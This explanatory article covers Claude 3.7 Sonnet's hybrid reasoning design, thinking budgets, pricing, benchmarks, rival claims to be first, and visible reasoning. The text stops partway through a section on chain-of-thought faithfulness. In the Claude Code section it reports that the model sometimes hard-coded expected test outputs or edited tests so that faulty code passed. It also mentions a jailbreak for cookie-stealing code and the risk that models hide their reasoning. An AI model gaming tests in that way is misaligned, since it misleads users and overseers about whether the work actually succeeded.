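# Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the claim to be the first hybrid reasoning model

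## What Anthropic launched on 24 February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), called it "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market", meaning that users could choose whether the same model answered immediately or reasoned at length first.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which Amazon defines as the smallest units of text that a model can process, such as a word or a single character. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and predicts the next. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that replies immediately to a hard problem uses very little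 computation on it. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it uses more, and later predictions can build on those steps. Google researchers showed in 2022 that prompting large models to write such steps raised their scores on arithmetic word problems.

A reasoning model does this at length without prompting. Its developers train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024. By the day of Anthropic's launch, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen also had reasoning models, according to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, a blog post by the programmer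 Simon Willison with the same title as Anthropic's.

Vendors mostly sold reasoning models separately from their ordinary ones. OpenAI offered GPT-4o for quick replies and o1 for hard problems, and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, offered V3 and R1 for the same purposes. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, which the user has to wait and pay for, and it does little to improve a simple task such as rephrasing an email. Customers therefore had to pick a model for each task, although a few models released before Claude 3.7 Sonnet already let users turn reasoning on or off.

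### One set of weights, two modes

Anthropic named the model's two ways of answering standard mode and extended thinking. In standard mode, the model replied directly, as an improved version of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Willison explains that Anthropic skipped the number 3.6 because users had already given that name to an October 2024 update of 3.5.) With extended thinking on, the model wrote a chain of thought before its answer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published the same day, says the setting lets "the very same model" spend more time and effort on a question, rather than switching to a different one.

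Anthropic does not publish those weights, so outsiders cannot verify this, but what it disclosed about the mechanism is consistent with the claim. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the switch works through text in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the user's message. This text states a maximum number of thinking tokens. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before its final answer, which it did when the setting was on.

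The model returned its reasoning separately from its answer. The Claude app showed the reasoning in its own section before the reply. The API, an interface that lets developers' software send requests to the model, returned the two parts as labelled blocks of data. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation has a block of type "thinking" followed by one of type "text".

One example in the system card is a question about the probability of rolling at least one six with three dice. In the thinking block, the model first calculated the chance of rolling no six, (5/6)³ = 125/216, or about 0.579, and subtracted it from 1 to get 91/216, or about 0.421. It then gave 42.13% in the answer block and repeated the derivation in three short numbered steps. The reasoning was hardly longer than the answer on this easy question, but it could be many times longer on a hard one.

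In standard mode, developers could still prompt the model to write out its reasoning steps, and Anthropic recommends this to anyone who wants less reasoning than extended thinking's minimum. These steps are part of the answer, and no thinking budget applies to them. For extended thinking, Anthropic told developers in its launch documentation to start by removing all their instructions for step-by-step reasoning, see how the model reasoned without them, and add guidance only if it still seemed necessary.

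The two modes behaved differently despite sharing the same weights. Anthropic tested both on internal sets of harmful and borderline requests and counted how often the model refused when a safe, helpful answer was possible. Anthropic reports that, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such refusals fell by 45% in standard mode and 31% in extended thinking, but it included only the 45% figure in the launch post.

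People on free and paid plans could use the model from the first day, but extended thinking required a paid plan or developer access. Businesses could also use the model through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer models from several companies.

### What Anthropic left out about training

The system card describes the training in general terms. The data were a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, non-public material from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic says it used no customer prompts or outputs. It trained the model first using methods such as word prediction, then using human feedback, and applied Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles.

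Anthropic says little about how it trained the model for extended thinking, beyond that it used reinforcement learning. It does not say which problems it trained the model on, how it scored the attempts, or how the model learned to stay within a token limit. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the number of parameters and the architecture are also undisclosed.

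Anthropic writes that it optimized "somewhat less" for mathematics and programming competitions and more for the tasks that businesses bring to language models. It also left the chain of thought out of its character training, the stage that gives Claude its usual tone, to give the model as much freedom as possible in reaching an answer. During development, it tested six snapshots of the model in both modes "where possible", starting from an early one with minimal fine-tuning. Extended thinking was therefore probably present well before the final version, but the tests don't show whether the model learned the two modes together or in sequence.

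### The thinking budget

People using the Claude app could turn extended thinking on or off. Developers could also set a thinking budget, a limit in tokens on the reasoning before the answer. Anthropic said in its launch post that developers could choose any limit up to the model's maximum output of 128,000 tokens, though its prompting guide gives a minimum of 1,024.

Thinking tokens counted toward a second setting, max_tokens, which capped the whole response. A developer who wanted 16,000 tokens of thinking and a 1,000-token answer had to set max_tokens to at least 17,000, and using all 128,000 tokens for thinking would leave none for the answer. Outputs of that length were also a beta feature at launch, available only to requests with a special header. Amazon said the limit was 64,000 tokens without the header.

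With earlier Claude models, if the prompt and max_tokens together exceeded the context window (the most text a model can handle at once), Anthropic's system silently lowered max_tokens to fit. Large budgets made this risky, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the system returned an error instead. Requests with budgets above 32,000 tokens could also run long enough for network connections to time out, so Anthropic advised developers to use batch processing, which lets them submit requests together and collect the results later.

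It is less clear how strictly the budget limited the model. The launch post described thinking for "no more than N tokens", and the companion post described precise control, but DeepLearning.AI's article calls the budget a rough target and says actual use may differ. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, documentation from 2026 that covers later Claude models, similarly calls the budget a target and max_tokens the hard limit.

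The looser description fits the mechanism better, because a number in a system prompt is an instruction, which a model can follow approximately. The 2026 documentation illustrates the mechanism with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic can cache its processing of a repeated prompt so that the next request does not have to repeat all of it. When the budget in the demonstration changed from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the system had to reprocess 1,370 cached tokens, because the budget is written into the prompt and changing it changed the prompt. A developer who needed a guaranteed ceiling on cost with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore better off relying on max_tokens.

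The model more often used too little of its budget than too much. Anthropic notes that the model may not use all of it, especially when the budget is above 32,000 tokens. For some requests, it used very little of it. According to the prompting guide, the model typically reasoned for only a few seconds when asked to plan a week's holiday in Japan.

### What longer reasoning bought, and what it cost

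Anthropic measured the effect of longer reasoning on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. It let the model use different amounts of thinking on each problem and plotted accuracy against tokens. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. As a formula,

accuracy ≈ a + b × log(thinking tokens),

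where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Under such a rule each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens helps as much as going from 32,000 to 64,000, although the second step takes 32 times as many additional tokens. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

Anthropic notes that here too the model generally stopped before using its whole budget. The curve is good evidence that the budget helped in mathematics, where a longer derivation leaves room to try another approach or catch an error. It is weaker evidence about other work. Anthropic told developers that some tasks would gain more from a better prompt in standard mode than from extended thinking.

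The price per token was the same in both modes and the same as for earlier Sonnet models: $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Thinking tokens counted as output. Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000:

| Thinking tokens used | Prompt | Answer | Thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard mode) | $0.006 | $0.015 | – | $0.021 |
| 6,000 | $0.006 | $0.015 | $0.090 | $0.111 |
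| 16,000 | $0.006 | $0.015 | $0.240 | $0.261 |

The same question with an answer of the same length costs more than twelve times as much when the model uses 16,000 thinking tokens. Developers paid only for the tokens the model wrote, so if they set a budget of 16,000 and the model finished after 6,000, the bill was less than half what it would have been had the model used the full budget (middle row).

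These prices, combined with the logarithmic curve, explain why a developer would want to control how much the model thinks as well as whether it thinks at all. Doubling the thinking tokens from 1,000 to 2,000 cost an extra 1.5 cents, while doubling them from 32,000 to 64,000 cost an extra 48 cents for about the same gain in accuracy. The extra 48 cents might be worth paying for a difficult proof, but not for sorting customer emails.

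### The argument for a single model

Anthropic argued that reasoning should be a built-in ability of leading models "rather than a separate model entirely", just as people use a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection. Kate Jensen, the company's head of revenue, made the same comparison in Amazon's announcement of the model.

The analogy is weak evidence. Facts about brains don't show whether one neural network or two will give better results for the same training cost, and neither of Anthropic's launch posts reports an experiment that compares the two options. The analogy also fits the product imperfectly. A person usually notices without help that a question is hard, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the user had to notice and turn on extended thinking. The model could then stop early when it had reasoned enough. Anthropic let the model make more of the decision about when to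 think only in later models, with what it calls adaptive thinking.

The practical case for combining both modes in one model is better. Anthropic found that prompts worked similarly in both modes, and the price per token was the same. A developer could therefore start in standard mode, give the requests that failed a small thinking budget, and raise it until the results were good enough, as Anthropic's launch documentation recommends. With separate models, the developer would have had to move the difficult requests to a model with its own price and behavior, and test everything again. Anthropic saved less work for itself, since it still had to run its safety evaluations in both modes.

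The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model* contrasted Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's but noted that OpenAI had recently announced a plan to unify its models. On that reading, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in releasing the design but was not the only company with the idea.

### Claude Code

Alongside the model, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool for programmers, as a limited research preview. It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A developer could describe a task, and Claude would search and read the code, edit files, write and run tests, and send the changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Anthropic reported that in early testing the tool completed tasks in one pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand.

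The system card warns that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Most often the code returned the values the tests expected, but in other cases the model changed the tests to match its faulty output. This typically happened after several attempts at a real solution had failed. Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, in which the model found a way to score well without doing the intended task. User testing missed the problem because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers caught it in training transcripts. Anthropic made partial fixes before launch and advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

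By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product, Claude Code also ran in code editors, a desktop app and the browser, and could split a task among several agents or repeat it on a schedule. By December 2026, a developer could use one conversation to have Claude coordinate parallel cloud sessions that shared code, instructions and memory, according to Anthropic's Japanese documentation page *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*.

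## Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first hybrid reasoning model

Whether the claim is true depends on what "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market" means. Anthropic did not define the term, but its launch post also called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "both an ordinary LLM and a reasoning model in one" (an LLM is a large language model). By that description, any earlier model that could work as both with one set of weights would disprove the claim.

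Narrower readings are possible. Anthropic may have meant the first such model that a company sold, or the first from a leading laboratory. One could also credit it with the first reasoning limit that users could set in tokens. Five earlier releases bear on these readings:

| Model | Developer | Date | How users turned reasoning on | Same weights for both modes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dualformer | Meta | October 2024 | Control token | Yes |
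| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 January 2025 | System prompt | Yes |
| Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct-Preview | IBM | 7 February 2025 | Flag in the request | Yes |
| DeepHermes 3 Preview | Nous Research | 14 February 2025 | System prompt | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 19 February 2025 | "Think" button | Probably not |

### Dualformer, a research model for puzzles

The idea of training one network for both modes is older than any of the products. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to find the shortest path through a maze and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Each training example contained the puzzle, a record of how a standard search algorithm had solved it, and the solution. The researchers randomly deleted parts of the search record, and about 5% of the time they deleted all of it. The networks therefore learned to solve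 puzzles both with and without writing out a search.

Users chose the mode by adding a single token after the puzzle. The token "create" made the network start writing a record of its search, and "plan" made it write the solution directly. With neither token, the network could do either, depending on the puzzle.

The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 new mazes, with 64 attempts at each. On the largest mazes, Dualformer with reasoning found a shortest path at least once in 97.6% of cases, compared with 93.3% for a network trained only on complete search records. Without reasoning, Dualformer managed 80%, compared with 30% for a network trained only on solutions. Anthropic argued for a single model in its launch posts but did not compare it with specialized models in this way. However, results from mazes may not carry over to large language models.

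Dualformer does little to weaken Anthropic's claim. Its maze network had 15 million parameters and could only solve mazes. Su and colleagues also applied their training method to two general language models, but only to improve their answers to mathematics problems. Meta published the code as research and did not offer a product.

### Three language models that came earlier

InternLM3-8B-Instruct is a stronger counterexample because it was a general language model that anyone could download. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released the eight-billion-parameter model 40 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. InternLM's documentation describes a deep thinking mode, which uses a long chain of thought for complicated problems, and a normal mode for conversation. The Chinese blogger 刘聪NLP (2025) tested the model on its public website and explained in *实测书生系列开源的最新模型-InternLM3-8B* that different system prompts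 selected the two modes.

The laboratory made a similar claim. Its announcement on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, said InternLM3 had for the first time combined ordinary dialogue and deep thinking in a general model. The Chinese wording could mean a first for the world or only for the InternLM series. In thinking mode, the model scored 83% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 20% on the much harder AIME 2024. The documentation gives no normal-mode scores on these two tests, so it doesn't show how much the thinking helped.

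IBM followed with Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct-Preview, which the hosting company Featherless dates to 7 February on its page *ibm-granite/granite-3.2-8b-instruct-preview* (2025). In *Bringing reasoning to Granite*, two IBM managers, Cox and Soule, explain that the company applied reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary model, Granite 3.1 8B Instruct. DeepSeek had taught small models to reason by distillation, fine-tuning them on many reasoning examples written by its larger model R1. Cox and Soule argue that IBM's method better preserved the original model's safety and general performance, and they report that DeepSeek's small distilled models got worse at general tasks. They do not say how IBM scored the model's attempts during training.

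Developers turned on Granite's reasoning by passing a flag with the request; otherwise, the model ran normally. IBM added the switch mainly to reduce cost, which Cox and Soule illustrate with the question "Where is Rome?". In one test, DeepSeek-R1 took up to 50.9 seconds to answer and wrote several paragraphs reasoning about how to approach the question. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, gave nearly the same answer in 11.2 seconds. Such delays add up in an agent, a program that calls a model many times to complete a task.

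The example fairly illustrates wasted reasoning, but the numbers are rough. They come from a single test on another company's servers, and 11.2 seconds is slow for such a simple question, which suggests the servers caused some of the delay. Neither model was Granite, so the test does not show how much time IBM's switch saved.

IBM's other reason, besides cost, was that extra reasoning can make the response to many common queries worse, according to David Cox, one of the two managers (VentureBeat, 2025). He also said that "reasoning is not something a model is, it's something a model does", which is close to Anthropic's argument for a single model.

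That interview accompanied the full release of Granite 3.2, which IBM (2025) announced on 26 February with the reasoning switch in models of two and eight billion parameters. Anthropic was first by two days if Granite's switch is dated from this announcement, but IBM was first by 17 days if it is dated from the preview.

The third of these models, DeepHermes 3 Preview, came from Nous Research, a New York group that retrains other companies' open models. Nous Research lists the eight-billion-parameter version under 14 February, ten days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model card, *DeepHermes 3*, correctly describes it as "one of the first models in the world" to unify the two modes, a more careful claim than Anthropic's.

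Users had to enter a particular system prompt to turn reasoning on. It described the model as a deep-thinking AI that could use extremely long chains of thought, with instructions to put them between tags before its answer. With other system prompts, the model answered directly. Text in the system prompt also controlled Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic's software inserted that text and included a token limit.

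Nous disclosed more than Anthropic about how a model can learn both modes. According to Kowatek's *Nous Research launches toggle-on reasoning AI DeepHermes-3* (2025), a repost of a VentureBeat article, a team member said the training data contained one million outputs without a chain of thought and 150,000 with one, so about 13% of the examples included reasoning. A later version with 24 billion parameters learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, according to its model card.

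Although DeepHermes 3 was less polished than Claude, it ran both with and without reasoning on the same weights. Some testers found that reasoning started correctly on the first reply but stopped later in the conversation. The model also scored 67% on MATH, a test of competition problems, against 89.1% for a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

### Grok 3 and the "Think" button

Unlike these three models, Grok 3 was a large commercial product. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said in *Grok 3 Beta* (19 February 2025) that users could press a "Think" button to make Grok 3 reason before answering. Subscribers to the social network X's Premium+ plan got the button immediately. xAI also reported that an early version of Grok 3 had ranked first in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on models' answers. If any product with both modes under one name counts as a hybrid, xAI, a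 leading laboratory, was selling one five days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The announcement does not make clear whether Grok 3 used the same weights with and without reasoning. One passage describes its performance "with reasoning turned off", which suggests one model with two modes. Elsewhere, xAI calls Grok 3 (Think) and Grok 3 mini (Think) "two beta reasoning models" and promises developers "both the standard and reasoning models". Notebookcheck also listed the reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separate models at the time. But separate names do not prove that the weights differed, since xAI later sold Grok 4 Fast to developers under two names, one for each mode, although both ran on the same weights.

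The best evidence comes from that later release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), published that September, says "Previously, separate reasoning modes required distinct models", whereas the new model used the same weights for both. VentureBeat's *What to know about Grok 4 Fast for enterprise use cases* read this as referring to earlier xAI models. xAI did not name Grok 3, but VentureBeat's reading is likely right, because the statement would have been false of the industry as a whole once Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released almost seven months earlier. Grok 3's two modes were therefore probably separate models with different weights.

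### The token budget

Anthropic has a better claim to being the first to offer a thinking budget. InternLM3, Granite, DeepHermes 3 and Grok 3 let users turn reasoning on or off. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, let developers choose low, medium or high effort, but not set a number of tokens (OpenAI, 2025). *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes Anthropic's budget as a refinement of such controls, and counts three levels of reasoning for OpenAI's o1 and two for Grok 3.

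Claude's budget covered only its reasoning. Developers could already cap the total length of a model's output, but this is a poor way to limit reasoning because the model may hit the cap before it reaches its answer. The card for the larger version of DeepHermes 3 includes a warning about this problem. Its sample code allows 2,500 tokens, but the model can use up to 13,000 on a hard problem.

None of the five earlier models had such a budget, so Anthropic was ahead of them on this point. But its launch post lists the budget separately from the two modes, as an additional feature for developers, and the claim to be first did not mention it.

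### How the press treated the claim

Reporters mostly passed the claim on without checking it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning model can think* (2025) attributed it to the company and explained what "hybrid" meant. Amazon, which sold access to the model, also attributed the words "first-of-its-kind" to Anthropic. But Amazon said without attribution that Claude differed from other models on the market because it could both answer normally and reason, although three downloadable models could already do both.

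The Decoder made a smaller claim, calling Claude 3.7 Sonnet Anthropic's first model with reasoning. Willison also made a smaller claim, writing that Anthropic was applying "the same trick" as its competitors, by which he meant reasoning in general. He did not discuss whether the combination of modes was new. Neither The Decoder, Willison nor SiliconANGLE mentioned InternLM3, the Granite preview or DeepHermes 3.

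VentureBeat had made a similar claim about DeepHermes 3 earlier that month, in a headline that survives in Fast Feed's *‘Personalized, unrestricted’ AI lab Nous Research launches first toggle-on reasoning model*. That claim was also wrong, because InternLM3 and the Granite preview had come out before DeepHermes 3.

IBM had the most obvious reason to object, because its preview came first. Brodsky's *Think smart, not hard*, an article on IBM's website, does not mention this. It presented Claude's hybrid reasoning as a shift in the field and said IBM's Granite models were "also adopting similar toggling features". This is weak evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the article was about the cost of reasoning and did not examine who had the idea first.

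### What "on the market" can rescue

The best defense of Anthropic's claim relies on the words "on the market". The three earlier language models were small and free. IBM released its preview in an experimental section of its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and let people run it for free on IBM's own platform. The earlier models were also much less capable. InternLM3 solved 20% of the AIME 2024 problems in thinking mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 80%, although it used parallel sampling, which means generating many answers and selecting one. Before 24 February, a business probably could not buy a top model with both modes in one set of weights.

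But "on the market" can also mean available to customers, whether or not they pay. IBM released its preview under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, and offered it on watsonx.ai, its AI platform for businesses. The license for DeepHermes 3 also allowed commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission because Nous had built it on Meta's Llama. Businesses could therefore have built products on a hybrid model before Anthropic released one. At least one of the earlier models, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was a regular release rather than a preview.

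Anthropic's own use of "on the market" fits either meaning. The launch post also contrasts Claude with "other reasoning models on the market", and its benchmark comparison includes DeepSeek-R1. Anyone could download R1 for free, but DeepSeek also charged for access to it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not the first hybrid reasoning model, because InternLM3, the Granite preview and DeepHermes 3 had already combined reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one set of weights. Anthropic was probably the first to sell such a model as a paid product, and the first leading laboratory to release one. Both claims depend on Grok 3 having used separate weights for the two modes, which xAI has not explicitly confirmed.

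## How it compared with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main competitors at OpenAI were two reasoning models: the full version of o1, from December 2024, and the smaller o3-mini, from 31 January 2025. OpenAI sold both alongside GPT-4o, its model for ordinary replies. In February 2025 the products compared as follows:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could answer without reasoning | Yes | No | No |
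| Control over reasoning | On/off switch and token budget | Effort level | Effort level |
| Raw reasoning visible | Yes | No | No |
| Image input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price per million input tokens | $3 | $15 | $1.10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $60 | $4.40 |

OpenAI's prices are those that Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, recorded on the day o3-mini came out.

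### Choosing a model, choosing an effort level

Willison said users now had to decide whether a prompt would run best on GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini or the more expensive o1 Pro. These models differed in knowledge and accepted inputs as well as in how long they reasoned. OpenAI described o3-mini as a specialist for technical subjects and kept o1 as its reasoning model with broader general knowledge. Developers had to use o1 for reasoning about images. With Claude, turning on extended thinking didn't change what the model knew or what kinds of input it accepted.

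ChatGPT hid part of this complexity. Free users could select "Reason" in the message box, which looked much like Claude's switch but sent the question to o3-mini. Anthropic, by contrast, offered extended thinking only to paying customers.

According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, another DeepLearning.AI article, o3-mini had three effort levels, and higher levels used more reasoning tokens, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. No level turned reasoning off, so a developer who wanted an immediate answer had to send the request to GPT-4o. With effort levels, developers don't need to guess how many tokens a problem will take, but it is harder to predict the bill than with a token budget.

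Like Anthropic, OpenAI billed reasoning tokens as output, though its customers could not read them. *TAI #141*, a Towards AI newsletter, welcomed Anthropic's decision to charge the same price in both modes, saying that OpenAI and DeepSeek charged a large premium for reasoning. OpenAI's o1 did cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o, but o3-mini cost less than half as much as GPT-4o and, for output, less than a third as much as Claude.

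In one of Willison's tests, summarizing an online discussion with o3-mini took 18,936 input tokens and 2,905 output tokens, and cost 3.4 cents. The same numbers of tokens would have cost 10 cents at Claude's prices and 46 cents at o1's, though in practice each model would have used a different number.

### The scores at launch

Anthropic's launch table included GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and AIME 2024, the mathematics contest described earlier. It also included SWE-bench Verified, in which the model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects by editing the code. In TAU-bench, another test in the table, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, using software tools and following the company's policy.

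Towards AI, *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* and Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic brings ‘extended thinking’ to Claude*, reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | Claude, without parallel sampling | Mode used | Claude, with parallel sampling | o1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 78.2 | Extended thinking | 84.8 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 61.3 | Extended thinking | 80.0 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
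| SWE-bench Verified | 62.3 | Standard | 70.3 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| TAU-bench, retail | 81.2 | Standard | – | 73.5 | – |
| TAU-bench, airline | 58.4 | Standard | – | 54.2 | – |

In mathematics, o3-mini scored 26 points higher than a single attempt by Claude, which fits Anthropic's statement that it had optimized the model less for competitions. o1's AIME score probably comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts, a method OpenAI also used in its own charts. If so, the fair comparison is with Claude's 80.0%.

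The three models were too close on GPQA to rank with confidence. The text descriptions of the charts on OpenAI's page give o3-mini 77.0%, which would put it behind Claude instead of ahead.

Claude's 13-point lead over o3-mini in coding depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model find files, edit them and run tests. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% with one public scaffold and 61% with its own internal tools. The second figure is close to Claude's, but OpenAI described that setup as an attempt to get the most out of the model, while Anthropic used a deliberately simple one.

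### How Anthropic got its highest numbers

For the main SWE-bench result, Anthropic gave Claude a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and a "planning tool" in which it could write down its thoughts. The model worked in standard mode and had one attempt at each problem. Eleven of the 500 problems could not run on Anthropic's systems, and Claude solved 63.7% of the other 489. Anthropic counted the 11 as failures, as the public leaderboard would, which lowered the score:

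0.637 × 489 / 500 ≈ 0.623, or 62.3%.

The 70.3% score came from parallel sampling. Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The 70.3% covers only the 489 problems, and counting the other 11 as failures would lower it to 68.8%. On the same set of problems, parallel sampling added 6.6 points, less than the 8-point difference between 62.3% and 70.3%.

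The 84.8% on GPQA took far more computation. Anthropic used the equivalent of 256 independent attempts, with a thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens, and again used a scoring model without access to the correct answer to choose among them. At Claude's list price, one attempt using the full budget would cost 96 cents, and 256 would cost about $246 per question. The real cost was probably much lower, because the model usually stopped early. Customers could not buy this result, since the released model did not offer parallel sampling. According to the headline of Buntz's article, Claude could solve complex physics problems with 96.5% accuracy, but that figure came from the physics part of the same experiment.

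Most of Claude's clearest wins over OpenAI thus came without extended thinking. Turning it on raised the GPQA score from 68.0% to 78.2%, enough to pass o1 but not o3-mini. It raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 90.8% to 93.2%. Anthropic published only standard-mode results for coding and tool use. A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post from launch day, asked why the company had not run those tests with its reasoning mode. Anthropic gave no reason in its launch posts. Parallel sampling isn't evidence for the hybrid design either, because it works with any model that can attempt a problem more than once.

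Reasoning may still have contributed to the standard-mode scores. In both SWE-bench and TAU-bench, the planning tool let Claude reason in writing while it worked, outside extended thinking. For TAU-bench, Anthropic also added instructions on using that tool to the airline policy and raised the step limit from 30 to 100, although most runs took fewer than 30. Because both modes used the same weights, the reinforcement learning behind extended thinking could also have improved standard mode. Measuring that effect would have required comparing the model with a version trained without extended thinking, and Anthropic published no such comparison.

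### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers ran both modes on wider sets of tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from that July, tested them alongside o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of its tests show where extended thinking helped, again in percent:

| Test | Claude, standard | Claude, extended thinking | o4-mini |
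|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.2 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 67.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | 56.4 | 60.0 | 61.2 |

The GPQA and AIME scores with extended thinking are close to Anthropic's own single-attempt results, which makes Anthropic's results more credible. Extended thinking doubled the mathematics score and added 24 points on self-contained programming problems. It added less than four points on GAIA, which is closer to the agent work that Anthropic did not test with extended thinking.

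The testing company Vals AI (2025) found a similarly small gain on a mix of tests that included tax, law and finance. It gave all reasoning models the same limits on thinking and output tokens. According to *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, an early review, Claude averaged 75.2% in standard mode, ahead of o3-mini's 73.9%, and 79% with extended thinking, behind o1's 81.5%. The review attributes o1's lead to its 96.5% on MedQA, a test of medical questions, where Claude scored 90.2% with extended thinking.

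Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens, took first place in the Aider Polyglot coding test, which Willison (2025), in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, called a favorite independent benchmark. It completed 64.9% of the tasks for $36.83. High-effort o1 came third and cost far more. A pairing of DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second, scoring almost as well as the new model at a much lower cost.

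*Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* judged Claude to be "less of a reasoning model" than its rivals, because it thought for a shorter time and seemed to gain less from thinking. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, extended thinking hardly changed Claude's score. Håvard Ihle, who created the test, guessed that Anthropic had used less reinforcement learning than OpenAI, at least on code. Ihle pointed out that o3-mini failed in 8% of cases and Claude in 34%. Ihle added that developers can easily train a model to write code that runs, because a computer can check whether it does. Neither company disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used, so outsiders cannot check the guess.

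Other tests showed a large benefit from extended thinking. On an extended version of the New York Times puzzle Connections, Claude ranked eleventh in standard mode and fourth with extended thinking, behind o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. On a test of finding the theme that links several examples, it rose from sixth to first.

### Why Anthropic showed the reasoning

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1 and o3-mini, while Anthropic showed Claude's. Anthropic argued that people could check an answer more easily if they saw how the model had reached it. Developers could also use the reasoning to improve their prompts, and safety researchers could look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its reply to the user. Anthropic had found such contradictions useful in earlier research on deception.

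Anthropic also gave reasons against showing the model's reasoning. The reasoning could contain wrong or half-formed ideas, and its tone was more detached than Claude's usual one. People trying to get around the model's safeguards could study the reasoning to see what worked. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that people would read its reasoning might start to hide some of it.

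*Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* also raises a commercial risk that Anthropic did not mention. Competitors could train their own models on the visible reasoning, as Nous Research had done with DeepSeek-R1's outputs for the larger DeepHermes 3. The review still supports Anthropic's decision to show the reasoning, at least for the time being. Anthropic called the feature a research preview and kept the option of changing it, which it later did.

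A filter hid part of the reasoning in the most dangerous cases. A classifier checked the text as Claude reasoned, and if it detected harmful content, the system encrypted the rest. The user then saw a notice that the remaining thought process was unavailable, but the model could still use it to write its answer. In one example from Anthropic's system card, someone uses a jailbreak to ask for code that steals login cookies from a website's visitors. The filter cuts off the reasoning just before the code, which would otherwise appear in full.

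### Whether the reasoning was faithful

Visible reasoning is useful for checking a model only if it includes what determined the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Nobody can compare the text directly with the model's internal process, so Anthropic tested faithfulness indirectly.

It asked Claude a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a clue pointing to a particular answer, *t*. It kept only the cases in which Claude had not chosen *t* the first time but did choose it with the clue. Since the clue was the only difference between the two prompts, it had probably caused the change. Anthropic then counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the clue as a reason for the answer:

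faithfulness = P(reasoning acknowledges the clue | answer ≠ *t* without the clue, answer = *t* with it).

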